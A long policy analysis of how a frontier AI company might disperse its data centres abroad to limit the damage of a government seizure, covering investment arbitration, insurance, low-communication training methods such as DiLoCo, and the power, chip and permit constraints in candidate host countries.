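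In February 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered an investigation and kept the measures in place. The court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* states that the shares have not been expropriated, because they still belong to a subsidiary of Wingtech, the Chinese parent. The subsidiary has only lost its majority of votes while the proceedings last. For Wingtech, this differed little from expropriation. According to Evertiq, Wingtech said that breaking the court's restrictions of November 2026 could bring fines of up to €300 million.

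Wingtech gave notice of a claim under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands in October 2025, starting a compulsory six-month negotiation period. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold*, a legal analysis of the case, argues that the minister's order alone probably did not amount to expropriation, because he had not yet used it to block any particular decision. A claim of unfair treatment has a lower threshold, but Wingtech would still have to prove more than a breach of Dutch law, such as bad faith or blatant disregard of the law.

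The treaty contains no exception for national security. The Netherlands would therefore have to rely on the general defence of necessity, and show that it faced a grave and imminent danger and had no less restrictive way to respond. Wingtech later put the damage at more than $8 billion, but Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reported that legal experts thought full compensation unlikely. By mid-November 2026, more than a year after Wingtech lost control of Nexperia, no tribunal had awarded it any compensation.

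An American AI company might have a weaker claim than Wingtech, even where a treaty covers it. Recent American treaties exempt measures that a state "considers necessary" for its essential security, which leaves much of the judgement to that state. The agreement with South Korea goes further, requiring a tribunal to find that the exception applies whenever a government invokes it. A government that took over a frontier data centre would almost certainly call it a security measure.

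The Netherlands has independent courts and a good reputation among foreign investors, so a cautious developer might choose it. Its reliable legal system did not keep Wingtech in control, and Wingtech lost control sooner because the court acted quickly. Wolters Kluwer notes that the minister acted just as the United States was extending export controls to companies like Nexperia, and suggests that he may have responded to American pressure. A host government could similarly act against an AI company's site as a favour to the home government.

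The same powers could help a developer's original owners after a seizure at home. Suppose the new management in California ordered a Dutch subsidiary to send back its weights and close the site. If obeying would damage the subsidiary, its local directors could ask the Enterprise Chamber to suspend the executives responsible and put the shares under an administrator. The site might then keep running under people chosen by the court.

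### Collecting an award

An investor that wins in arbitration still has to collect the money. More than 170 countries belong to the New York Convention of 1958, under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. If the losing state refuses to pay, the winner can ask courts in other countries to seize the state's property there. State immunity protects much of that property, including embassies and usually central bank reserves, so the winner mostly has to find commercial assets.

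Yukos was Russia's largest oil company when the state began to pursue it in 2003. The authorities imposed enormous tax claims and fines, froze its assets and forced it to sell its main production business. The state oil company Rosneft ended up with most of Yukos's assets. *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025), from the Polish research institute OSW, describes the case as politically motivated, because Yukos's principal shareholder, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, had criticised President Putin.

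Three holding companies that owned 70.5% of Yukos began arbitration against Russia in 2005 under the Energy Charter Treaty, an agreement that protects energy investments. They asked for at least $114 billion, according to IISD's *Yukos v. Russia*. The tribunal took until November 2009 to decide that it could hear the case. In July 2014 it found that Russia had indirectly expropriated Yukos. It deducted 25% from the damages because of Yukos's conduct over taxes and awarded the shareholders just over $50 billion, the largest sum in the history of such arbitration.

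Russia then spent more than ten years trying to annul the awards in the Netherlands, where the tribunal had sat. A Dutch court set them aside in 2016, an appeal court restored them in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge on 17 October 2025. With interest, the debt had passed $65 billion. On 2 March 2026 an English judge also dismissed Russia's objections to enforcement, apart from about $50 million in legal costs. Russia had argued that its opponents acquired Yukos corruptly, but the judge replied that "sinners, no less than … saints" could use the rules on enforcement, according to BCLP's *Latest Development in the USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga* (2026).

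The shareholders have so far collected very little. OSW lists the seizure of a plot of land in London and a 2024 sale of Russian trademarks, including vodka brands, for €1.6 million, or less than $30 for every million dollars Russia owes. Russia has appealed in England, where the Court of Appeal ordered it to deposit nearly £1 million because of a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost, according to Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*.

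Yukos is an extreme case, because few states would resist for so long over so large a sum. A Gulf monarchy with hundreds of billions of dollars invested abroad would also be much easier to collect from than Russia, and many states settle because they want to attract other investors. But even an ordinary arbitration takes several years. The Yukos claim took twenty years to reach the final Dutch ruling, long enough for a data centre to wear out at least three generations of chips.

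A tribunal could in theory order the host government to return the site, but under the standard American treaty text the state may pay damages instead. A tribunal can also issue temporary orders to preserve the parties' rights, but it cannot enforce them itself, and a government that wants the chips now may prefer to take them and pay damages later.

### Contracts and insurance

Where no treaty is available, a company can write some of the same protection into a contract with the host. Such a contract might fix taxes and electricity prices for 20 years, specify English law, and send disputes to arbitrators in London or Singapore. If the host broke the contract, the company could claim for breach without having to prove expropriation. The host would also waive its immunity, so that the company could enforce an award against the host's commercial assets. Such a contract would be useful in the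 United Arab Emirates, whose financial free zones in Abu Dhabi and Dubai already have their own common-law courts. But it would not physically protect the site, and the host could still order local staff to stop work.

Political risk insurance can provide money sooner. Private insurers sell it, as do public bodies such as the World Bank's Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency and the US International Development Finance Corporation. A policy typically covers expropriation, political violence and restrictions on moving money out of the country. After an expropriation, the insurer usually waits months, often six or twelve, to see whether the loss is lasting, then pays the agreed share of the loss and takes over the claim against the host government.

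If the US government owns the insurer, a host that seizes the site will owe money to Washington, which may discourage seizure. This deterrent depends on good relations between the company and its home government. Insurance against seizure by the host does not cover seizure by the home government. Cover for very large sites is also hard to find. Private insurers would struggle to provide more than a few billion dollars for one project, while a gigawatt data centre full of advanced chips costs tens of billions.

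Even a company that recovered the site's full value in cash after nine months would still need to find land, get a grid connection and wait its turn for chips. Replacing the lost capacity could take years.

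## Which AI work can be divided between distant sites

While a company waits to replace a lost site, its other sites have to take over the work. How well they can do this depends on how much data the chips need to exchange. A single cluster with an internet connection is enough to answer customers' questions, but training a frontier model has usually required the largest cluster the company could build.

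### Why training ties chips together

The most common way to divide training is data parallelism. The company puts a full copy of the model on each of several groups of chips and gives each group different data. Each group calculates a gradient, a list with one small proposed change for every weight. The groups average their gradients and apply the result to every copy, so that all the copies are identical when the next step starts. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, says that companies normally train a large model in one data centre because the groups must constantly exchange gradients.

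In a simplified example, a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and so does the list of changes to its weights. A link that carries one terabit a second needs 16 seconds to send that list. If the sites exchanged changes after every step, and each step took ten seconds of calculation, the chips would be idle for more than 60% of the time. If they exchanged changes only once every hundred steps, the transfer would add 16 seconds to 1,000 seconds of work, or about 1.6%.

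A company with enough money can also use faster links. In Reddy's simulation of a 1,000-kilometre fibre, one wavelength of light carries about 0.8 terabits a second, and a fibre can carry dozens of wavelengths. Twenty wavelengths would cut the transfer to about one second. Developers also avoid much of the wait by sending the changes for each layer of the model while the chips are still working on the next layer.

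The speed of light sets a minimum delay between sites that no amount of spending can remove. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip between sites 10,000 kilometres apart takes at least 100 milliseconds. This hardly matters if it happens once in a ten-second training step. But a large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips that share a copy must also pass intermediate results to each other many times within each step. If 200 of these exchanges had to wait for a round trip in sequence, they would add 20 seconds to the step. Developers therefore keep these exchanges on short links and use long ones only to average gradients.

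### Training across sites today

*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta divides training between buildings. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 processors in one building, and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several buildings. Only 11.3% of the traffic passes between buildings. The links between them can carry an eighth to a third of the traffic that the machines could send, and the slowest messages take about 85 microseconds, compared with 40 inside a building. Meta now wants to connect regions more than 200 kilometres apart, because no single place can power the clusters it plans. It has tested its methods with spools of up to 500 kilometres of fibre.

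Google also trains across data centres. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* explains that each "superpod", a large block of Google's own chips, holds one copy of the model, and that the superpods average their gradients within and between data centres. SemiAnalysis' *Multi Datacenter Training* forecast that Google would combine four campuses, one of them about 50 miles from the others, into a gigawatt-scale cluster by 2026. Microsoft has built a dedicated network that joins AI sites in different regions so they can share one large job, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*.

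Conventional training can work over much longer distances than Meta's. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights at two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart, in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, and kept more than 96% of the efficiency of a single site. The round trip took 21 milliseconds, roughly twice the minimum for light in fibre, so a 10,000-kilometre link would probably take longer than the theoretical minimum of 100 milliseconds. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, analyses a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometre fibre network and concludes that it is technically feasible.

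None of these companies has reported training a frontier model across a national border. American developers have had less reason to do so, and the sites would have to exchange model updates for months, during which an export control like the June order against Anthropic could stop the run at any point. Distance doesn't explain the lack of cross-border runs, since Toronto is closer to Chicago than Ashburn is.

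Smaller groups have already trained models across borders. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines in the United States, Europe and Asia. That size is substantial but far below the frontier, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out. The start-up could not pay for dedicated fibre between continents, so it used a method that needs much less communication.

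### Exchanging updates less often

That method came from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train alone for many steps before it sends anything. One round works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own data. The copies drift apart, and site m ends with the weights θₘ.
3. Each site sends the difference between its starting and final weights, θ − θₘ. With M sites, the average difference is Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ).
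4. A second optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and adjusts θ. It has momentum, which means that it partly continues in the direction of earlier rounds. This gives a much better model than simply averaging the copies.
5. Every site receives the new θ and the next round begins.

The DiLoCo training method, using eight groups of chips, performed as well as conventional training on a standard collection of web text while communicating 500 times less. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) then found in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that DiLoCo's results improved predictably as models grew.

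DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but still sends each update all at once, so the link is idle for most of the round and then has to carry the whole model. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments that the sites exchange at different times while training continues. It also sends each value in 4 bits, where ordinary training typically uses 16. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that the combination needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of plain data parallelism.

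In both versions, a slow or broken site can still hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removed this dependence. Each group of chips, a "learner", trains continuously and sends fragments to a central program. After a short wait, the program merges whatever has arrived, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data. A learner that drops out can rejoin with an up-to-date copy of the model. The learners can also use different generations of chip, which would suit a company whose sites opened in different years.

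The team tested models with up to 9 billion weights. In one comparison, a model with 5 billion weights averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on tests with images, while a conventionally trained one averaged 70.1 and 58.7. The team then simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so a chip failed about every half minute. With eight learners, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure and expand again later. The quality of the model barely changed.

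Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method on real links, training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, about what existing connections between data centres can provide, and training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation. If bandwidth had to grow in proportion to the model, a model with a trillion weights would need roughly 170 to 420 gigabits a second. One wavelength on an optical fibre can carry well over that, so bandwidth is no longer the main obstacle for a rich company.

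The greater uncertainty is whether the quality holds up in a model a hundred times larger. Reddy's simulations of two small models produced very different results. When a model was trained to completion on a very small task, the sites needed about 5 bits per value, and a site could miss 2% of the exchanges without much harm. Sending only 3 bits raised the final error by about 5%. One bit per value was enough for a language model with 70 million weights, but Reddy tested only the early part of its training. Nobody has published how many bits per value a large model needs near the end of training, when small improvements matter most.

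Frontier developers are also cautious about methods that change the result. Li and colleagues write that Meta in practice considers only "lossless" techniques, which leave the calculation the same, to avoid making models harder for its researchers to tune and debug. Miller (2026) reports in *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* that, as of July 2026, Google was still researching how to use idle capacity across its worldwide network for training. A company that doesn't fear a seizure can avoid these complications by paying for better links or bigger sites.

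### If some training sites disappear

Google designed Decoupled DiLoCo to tolerate hardware failures, and that tolerance would also help a company that lost a site to a government. Each learner holds a complete copy of the model, so the surviving sites could continue training. They would need permission from their host governments to keep exchanging weights and, if the merging program had been running at the lost site, another copy of it.

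They would also be slower. Suppose the illustrative company, with half of its chips at home and an eighth in each of four countries, loses its home sites a few days into a three-month training run. If all four foreign sites survive, they need about six months to finish the run. If only one survives, it needs two years, and competitors would have released several better models by then. The home government, which has the other half of the chips and a full copy of its own, could also finish in six months.

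A single surviving site could still train models that would have led the field a few years earlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. A site with an eighth of that capacity would have the equivalent of about 218,000, roughly twice the 103,000 that OpenAI used at the end of 2023. But its owners would have little chance of catching up with companies whose capacity was still growing several-fold each year.

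### Inference, trial runs and experiments

Inference is much easier to divide, because each request can go to a different site and the sites don't have to communicate. A typical question and answer amount to a few kilobytes of text. A distant site may take an extra 100 milliseconds to respond, but that matters little when an answer takes several seconds to write, and even less when an AI agent works on a task for hours.

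A new site can start inference soon after its machines are ready. Techopedia reported that Anthropic expected to be "ramping up Claude inference" within days of renting capacity at Colossus, a data centre in Tennessee. Copying a 2-terabyte model to a new site would take about 27 minutes, even over a modest link of 10 gigabits a second.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, involves both inference and weight updates. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts is a form of inference, so distant sites can do it and send back only the text and the scores. These sites must periodically receive updated weights. If the weights arrive late, the sites generate attempts with an outdated version of the model, and those attempts are less useful for training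 the current version. Developers can tolerate a lag of a few updates, so generating attempts suits distant sites better than adjusting the weights does.

A site that only generates a model's attempts depends on another site to train the model on them. If the company loses the training site, the generating site can keep serving customers with the last version of the model it received. It could also take over the training if it had the software and enough suitable chips.

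Research experiments are mostly separate, smaller training runs. Researchers try an idea on a small model, or compare several versions of a method, before committing a large cluster to it. Each run can stay inside one site, so only code, data and results have to move between sites. Many experiments don't need the newest weights, though those that test how to improve the latest model do. A very large experiment can need almost as many chips as the final training run, and then it has the same difficulties as that run.

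| Work | What it needs from the network | Must the site hold full weights? | Can it go on if other sites vanish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional training, a full copy at each site | Very fast dedicated links, with an exchange after every step | Yes | Yes, after a restart, but more slowly |
| Conventional training, layers split between sites | Fast links with little delay, used many times in each step | No | No, unless another site has the missing layers |
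| Low-communication training (DiLoCo and its successors) | Moderate links, with an exchange every few dozen or few hundred steps | Yes | Yes, more slowly; the latest version needs no restart |
| Inference | An ordinary connection to users | Normally yes | Yes, with the last version it received |
| Trial runs for reinforcement learning | Regular delivery of new weights; little traffic in return | Yes | It can make more attempts, but nothing learns from them |
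| Research experiments | Very little | Only for work on the latest model | Yes, if researchers can still reach it |

### How much compute each kind of work uses

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly equally between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. R&D took a larger share in 2024. From press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's split in 2025 was similar, with $4.1 billion (60%) spent on R&D compute and about $2.7 billion (40%) on inference.

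The training runs that produce released models account for a small part of R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated their share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. It was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that had published financial documents before going public. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research, and unreleased models. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations performed than of spending, because chips tend to stand idle more during research.

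If OpenAI's proportions still held in 2025, its final training runs used only about 5% of its total compute. A company could in principle spread most of the other 95% over many sites. But a final run that uses 5% of a year's compute in three months occupies 20% of the company's chips during that time. The illustrative company has only an eighth of its chips in any one host country, so it would have to train at home or link several foreign sites.

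Observers disagree about whether inference is overtaking training. Brookings cites the International Energy Agency, which wrote in 2026 that AI's energy use had "shifted decisively" towards inference, and a McKinsey projection that inference would use more energy than training from 2027. A 2025 report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute found the trend unclear, because greater demand for AI might lead developers to train larger models. Rapid growth also quickly makes estimates outdated. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 alone, more than 80% of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of 2025.

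The categories are also becoming harder to separate, because research increasingly uses inference. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work took about 12% of its R&D compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI agents that write code and analyse results can work at any site with a copy of the model. As they take over more of the research, a foreign site could continue more of the company's work without its headquarters, but it would also be more valuable to whoever seized it.

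### A usable copy at every site

The work that is easiest to place abroad therefore also spreads the model most widely. If the illustrative company serves its newest model from all five countries, it has at least five full copies, and a thief needs to reach only one of them. Trial runs for reinforcement learning are no safer, because the sites that generate them may hold versions that the company has not yet released.

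The company could try to avoid this by splitting the model so that no site had all the layers. Epoch AI describes similar experiments by Pluralis Research, which wanted machines with little memory to help train large models. Inference would be very slow if the model were split across continents, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has to pass through every layer. With half of the layers 10,000 kilometres away, each token would take at least 100 milliseconds longer, and an answer of 1,000 tokens at least 100 seconds longer. The sites could keep their chips busy by handling many requests at once, but each user would still have to wait.

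If the model were split between countries, a seizure by the home government would capture only some of the layers, so the government would gain much less, provided that the company kept no complete backup at home. But any host government could stop the model everywhere by shutting down its part. To guard against that, the company would need spare copies of each part in other countries, and a thief could then assemble the whole model by breaking into a few well-chosen sites.

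A simpler policy is to keep the newest models at home and send only older or smaller ones abroad. Many customers would hardly notice, and a thief abroad would get a less valuable model. But if the home government seized the company, it would have the only copy of the best model, and the foreign sites would have to compete using an inferior one.

A foreign site could run research experiments on a large stock of chips without holding the newest weights. It would still hold code and unpublished methods, which may be as valuable to a competitor as the weights. After a seizure at home, the site's staff could use the chips to train a new model, but they would have nothing to sell until it was ready.

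## Where large AI data centres can be built

Even a data centre used only for inference (answering customers' questions) needs thousands of advanced chips and a large, steady supply of electricity, and few countries have both. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres) belonging to nine American, Chinese and European companies. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, only 132 of these regions, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Twenty-four of those countries had chips for training, while the other nine had only chips suited to inference. Brazil was the only South American country among the 33, and South Africa the only African one.

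The European Union had 27 of the regions with AI chips, the United States 26 and China 22. These numbers make AI compute look more evenly spread than it is, because the census counted each region once, whatever its size, and left out private clusters such as Colossus in Tennessee. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put the EU's share of high-performance AI compute at less than 5% in 2025, compared with about three-quarters for the United States. They knew of no major AI cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

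Ordinary data centres are less geographically concentrated than frontier AI sites. McKinsey estimates that hyperscalers and companies that rent out data-centre space had 83 gigawatts of capacity worldwide in 2025, including 36 in the United States, 20 in China and 2.2 in Britain. Much of the remaining capacity, roughly 25 gigawatts, is in countries with experience running data centres that have never hosted a frontier AI site.

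A company that wants to rent data centres from an owner outside American control has even less choice. Epoch AI found that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

All the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than Anthropic's largest site, in Indiana, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Leicht counted about a million Trainium2 chips on the 2.2-gigawatt campus, more than 17 times the number of AI processors in the EU's public supercomputers. A Trainium2 does about two-thirds as many calculations per second as an Nvidia H100, so if every European processor matched an H100, the ratio would be about 12 to one. Many of them are older and slower, so the real gap is probably wider.

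### What a year's delay costs

To find out why companies prefer some countries, Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model that estimates what the same data centre would be worth to a hyperscaler in each of ten countries. The imaginary site draws 100 megawatts and runs Nvidia's GB200 chips. The largest AI sites were about ten times that size in early 2026, but most costs grow in proportion to capacity, so the comparison should hold roughly for them too. The calculation has four steps:

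1. The researchers estimate what the chips, building, cooling and power equipment cost in each country.
2. They estimate the time from project approval to first operation, as the average of two cases. In one, the owner waits for a grid connection. In the other, gas turbines or engines on the site supply power until the connection arrives. In both, the site needs another year to reach full capacity.
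3. They estimate income over 12 years. A GB200 earns $10 an hour at first and works 70% of the time. Its price falls as newer chips appear, and the owner replaces it after four years.
4. They subtract running costs and taxes, add a final value of eight times the site's average yearly earnings, and convert everything into today's money at a discount rate of about 6% a year.

The American version of the site is worth about $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value various setbacks would destroy.

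| Setback for the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| Climate as hot as the southern United States instead of Finland's | $60 million |

In the model, a one-year delay removes about 5.5% of the site's value, a larger loss than if the electricity price doubled. Discounting explains most of this loss, since at a 6% rate, money that arrives a year later is worth about 5.7% less today. A frontier developer would probably lose more, because competitors with working chips could use the year to train better models and win its customers.

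Electricity and local building costs don't matter much in choosing a location. Electricity costs less than 5% of the American site's yearly income. Bank of America estimates that chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the initial spending, and they cost much the same everywhere. India's cheap labour therefore doesn't make up for its slow construction.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) ranks first in the model and takes about 22 months from approval to first operation. The United States ranks second and takes 24. Britain takes 34 months, South Korea 40, and Germany, which ranks last, 42. The UAE site is worth about 3.5% more than the American one before any allowance for war. Changing the build time by a year or less can reorder the list. The United States would rank first if it built nine months faster and fifth if it took a year longer, while India would rise from fifth to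 second if it built a year faster.

The researchers acknowledge that their estimates for countries other than the United States are fairly weak. Their figure of 39 months for an Indian site on the grid, for example, relies mainly on two projects by one company. The model also assumes that a chip brings in the same income everywhere. When the researchers checked this against cloud prices, most countries were within 10% of each other, but South Korean prices were 23% higher. In the model, 5% more income raises a site's value by 8.5%, so if that premium lasted, it would far outweigh South Korea's slower construction.

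The model also leaves out the benefit of a site being beyond Washington's reach. Suppose the illustrative company's foreign half opens a year later than it would have at home. The delay reduces that half's value by about 5.5%, or the value of the whole by 2.7%. If the risk of a home seizure is 2% a year, the chance of one within the model's 12 years is about 22%. In a seizure, dispersal would save a tenth of the company's capacity on average, so the expected benefit is roughly 2%. How soon a site can open therefore matters almost as much as the host country's loyalty, because a slow host could lose the company more value than dispersal saves. The company would then have to rely on the deterrent effect to justify building there.

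### Grids, turbines and permits

The longest wait in building a large data centre is usually for a grid connection. One gigawatt is the output of a typical nuclear power station, and few grids have that much to spare in one place. Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected reported waiting times for new data centres: up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany, five to seven in Britain, more than five in Kanto (the region around Tokyo), and under three in Malaysia and Italy. In the United States, waits are generally one to three years, but up to seven in northern Virginia, which already has many data centres.

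Some requests in the queue are duplicates, because developers apply in several places for one project. People in the industry report that about two-thirds of data-centre requests disappear when applicants have to pay. But the equipment shortage is real. A large transformer, which changes the voltage between long-distance lines and users, now takes more than two years to arrive in North America and sometimes five, compared with about one before the coronavirus pandemic.

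Many American companies avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating power on the site. Colossus uses gas turbines with a capacity of about 460 megawatts. Under the model's assumptions, an American site with its own power starts in 18 months, compared with 30 for one that waits for the grid. But generating power on the site is getting slower, because large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive. GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold its production through 2028. On-site generation also works better for hundreds of megawatts than for several gigawatts. It would give a company little independence from a host government it worried about, since that government could cut off the gas.

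A site can sometimes connect to the grid sooner if its owner agrees to use less power when demand is highest. The International Energy Agency estimates that if data centres could do this 1% of the time, the existing American and European grids could support about 110 gigawatts of new data centres. An AI company that can move inference between countries can agree to this more easily, because its other sites can take over the work for a few hours.

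Much of the remaining delay depends on how quickly officials act. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, received its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying, and Anthropic's Indiana campus had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months. In June 2025, Abilene received its first Nvidia chips, and the European Commission collected 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its planned computing "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 chips. By December, Abilene had roughly 100,000 GB200 chips in operation, and the Commission had not yet issued its formal call for proposals. France has been quicker, and its government has prepared land permits for 12 sites and found four more that are near power stations and could connect almost at once.

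### Chips, money, cables and law

Data centres need chips as well as power, and the US government can decide who gets them. The UAE and Saudi Arabia need its approval for advanced Nvidia processors. According to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, the state-backed companies G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia received it in late 2025, subject to strict security and reporting conditions. Close allies have generally had easier access. The Biden administration's abandoned chip rule put Canada, Finland, Norway and Japan in its most favoured group, but not India, and a later administration could make a similar distinction.

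A hyperscaler that pays for construction from its own profits, as in the model, has plenty of capital. A smaller developer or a government would usually need partners, and wealthy countries don't always invest at home. Norway's government pension fund is about twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, but it is allowed to invest only abroad. Construction also needs engineers who know high-voltage systems and liquid cooling, and such engineers are scarce in most places.

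Data cables limit the choice of sites less than power does, because inference sends little data. But a country that depends on a few routes can lose much of its connection at once. In 2024, four undersea cables in the Red Sea were cut, disrupting about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. A data centre in the Gulf could keep running after such a break, but customers in Europe might have trouble reaching it.

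The law affects which work a country can host. Privacy rules may require companies to process some data locally, which brings inference to places they would otherwise reject as too slow or expensive. Copyright law can keep training out of a country. Japan has allowed developers to train on copyrighted works fairly freely since 2019, while developers in many European countries face more uncertainty.

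### Local consent at home and abroad

American builders have kept delays short by building in friendly states, often far from large cities, but this is becoming harder. Legislators have proposed blocking new data centres in Virginia, which has more of them than any other state, and even in Georgia and Oklahoma, which usually regulate industry lightly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium. Opponents worry about electricity bills, and some fear that AI will take their jobs. They won nearly all of the ballot measures that Bragg counted in November 2026.

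Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that the United States cannot build all the necessary capacity alone. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centres will need more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The American grid has about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity, but by one estimate it gained only about 50 gigawatts of steady supply between 2000 and 2023. The United States, its main allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone. The researchers also expect less opposition if no single country bears the whole burden.

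Electricity is a stronger argument for building abroad than public opinion. Residents of a Finnish or Canadian town may object to a nearby data centre for the same reasons as residents of a town in Virginia. The Dutch government restricted very large data centres to a few locations in 2022. Companies could win some consent by paying for new power plants and grid upgrades, and several governments now favour projects that do. Besides opposition from voters at home, American companies face Trump's threat to tax foreign sites.

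### Five possible hosts

The table compares five countries where an American developer might build. The rankings and most of the power information come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, whose model does not include Japan.

| Host | Rank in the model, out of ten | Power | Chips | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 1st before the war | About 22 months; the state can direct its utilities | US approval, with conditions | Iranian attack |
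| Finland | 3rd or 4th | Plentiful wind power and parallel permits, but some transmission bottlenecks | Close ally | Small grid |
| Canada | 3rd or 4th | Large hydroelectric resources | Close ally | Economic dependence on the United States |
| India | 5th | About 39 months on the grid | Outside the Biden rule's favoured group | Slow power lines and land disputes |
| Japan | Not included | More than five years around Tokyo | Close ally | Long queue for power |

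The size of the grid matters more as sites grow. A one-gigawatt site running at full power all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity. That is less than 1% of what India or Japan generates and less than 2% of Canada's output, but about a tenth of Finland's. Norway, which has hydropower and a cool climate, generates roughly twice as much as Finland, but the site would still use more than 5% of its output. The Nordic countries are therefore better suited to several medium-sized sites than to one very large campus.

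India could become much more attractive if it built faster. It already offers foreign data-centre operators a 20-year tax holiday. This could be worth more than $500 million to an eligible 100-megawatt site, about as much as opening a year earlier. But a typical power line between Indian states takes 30 to 36 months to build, and land disputes often add years.

Canada is the easiest foreign country to connect to an American training network. It also sends most of its exports to the United States, so its government would find it hard to keep a site running if the US government objected. Japan has more economic weight, but a company that started in Tokyo today might wait until the 2030s for full power, so it would do better to look elsewhere in the country.

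None of the five governments has a treaty under which an American company could bring its own claim. No candidate combines fast construction, an unconditional supply of chips and a strong position against Washington, so a company that wants several independent hosts must accept a different weakness in each.

### The Gulf campuses

The UAE has gone furthest in trying to become a host. The UAE–US AI Campus, announced during Trump's visit in May 2025, has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The original design covered ten square miles of Abu Dhabi, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. G42 leads the project, and its partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the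 United States.

The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. Construction began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, a G42 company, has finished the two buildings that will provide this capacity. The site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before normal operation. The completed buildings make up 4% of the planned campus.

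Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the host government hardly needs to expropriate the site to control it. A developer that rents capacity there relies for protection on its contract and on the government's wish to attract other tenants.

Saudi Arabia's Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of data centres. In September it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah on Gulf projects continuing despite the war. These plans are large for the region's grids. If the UAE campus ran at full power all year, it would use about 44 terawatt-hours, more than 5% of the roughly 800 that the six Gulf monarchies generated in 2023.

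### The strikes of March 2026

The war with Iran began in February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites. Two in the UAE took direct hits, and one in Bahrain was damaged by a nearby explosion. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, in calling this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. Banks and payment services were among the customers that lost access (Kahn, 2026).

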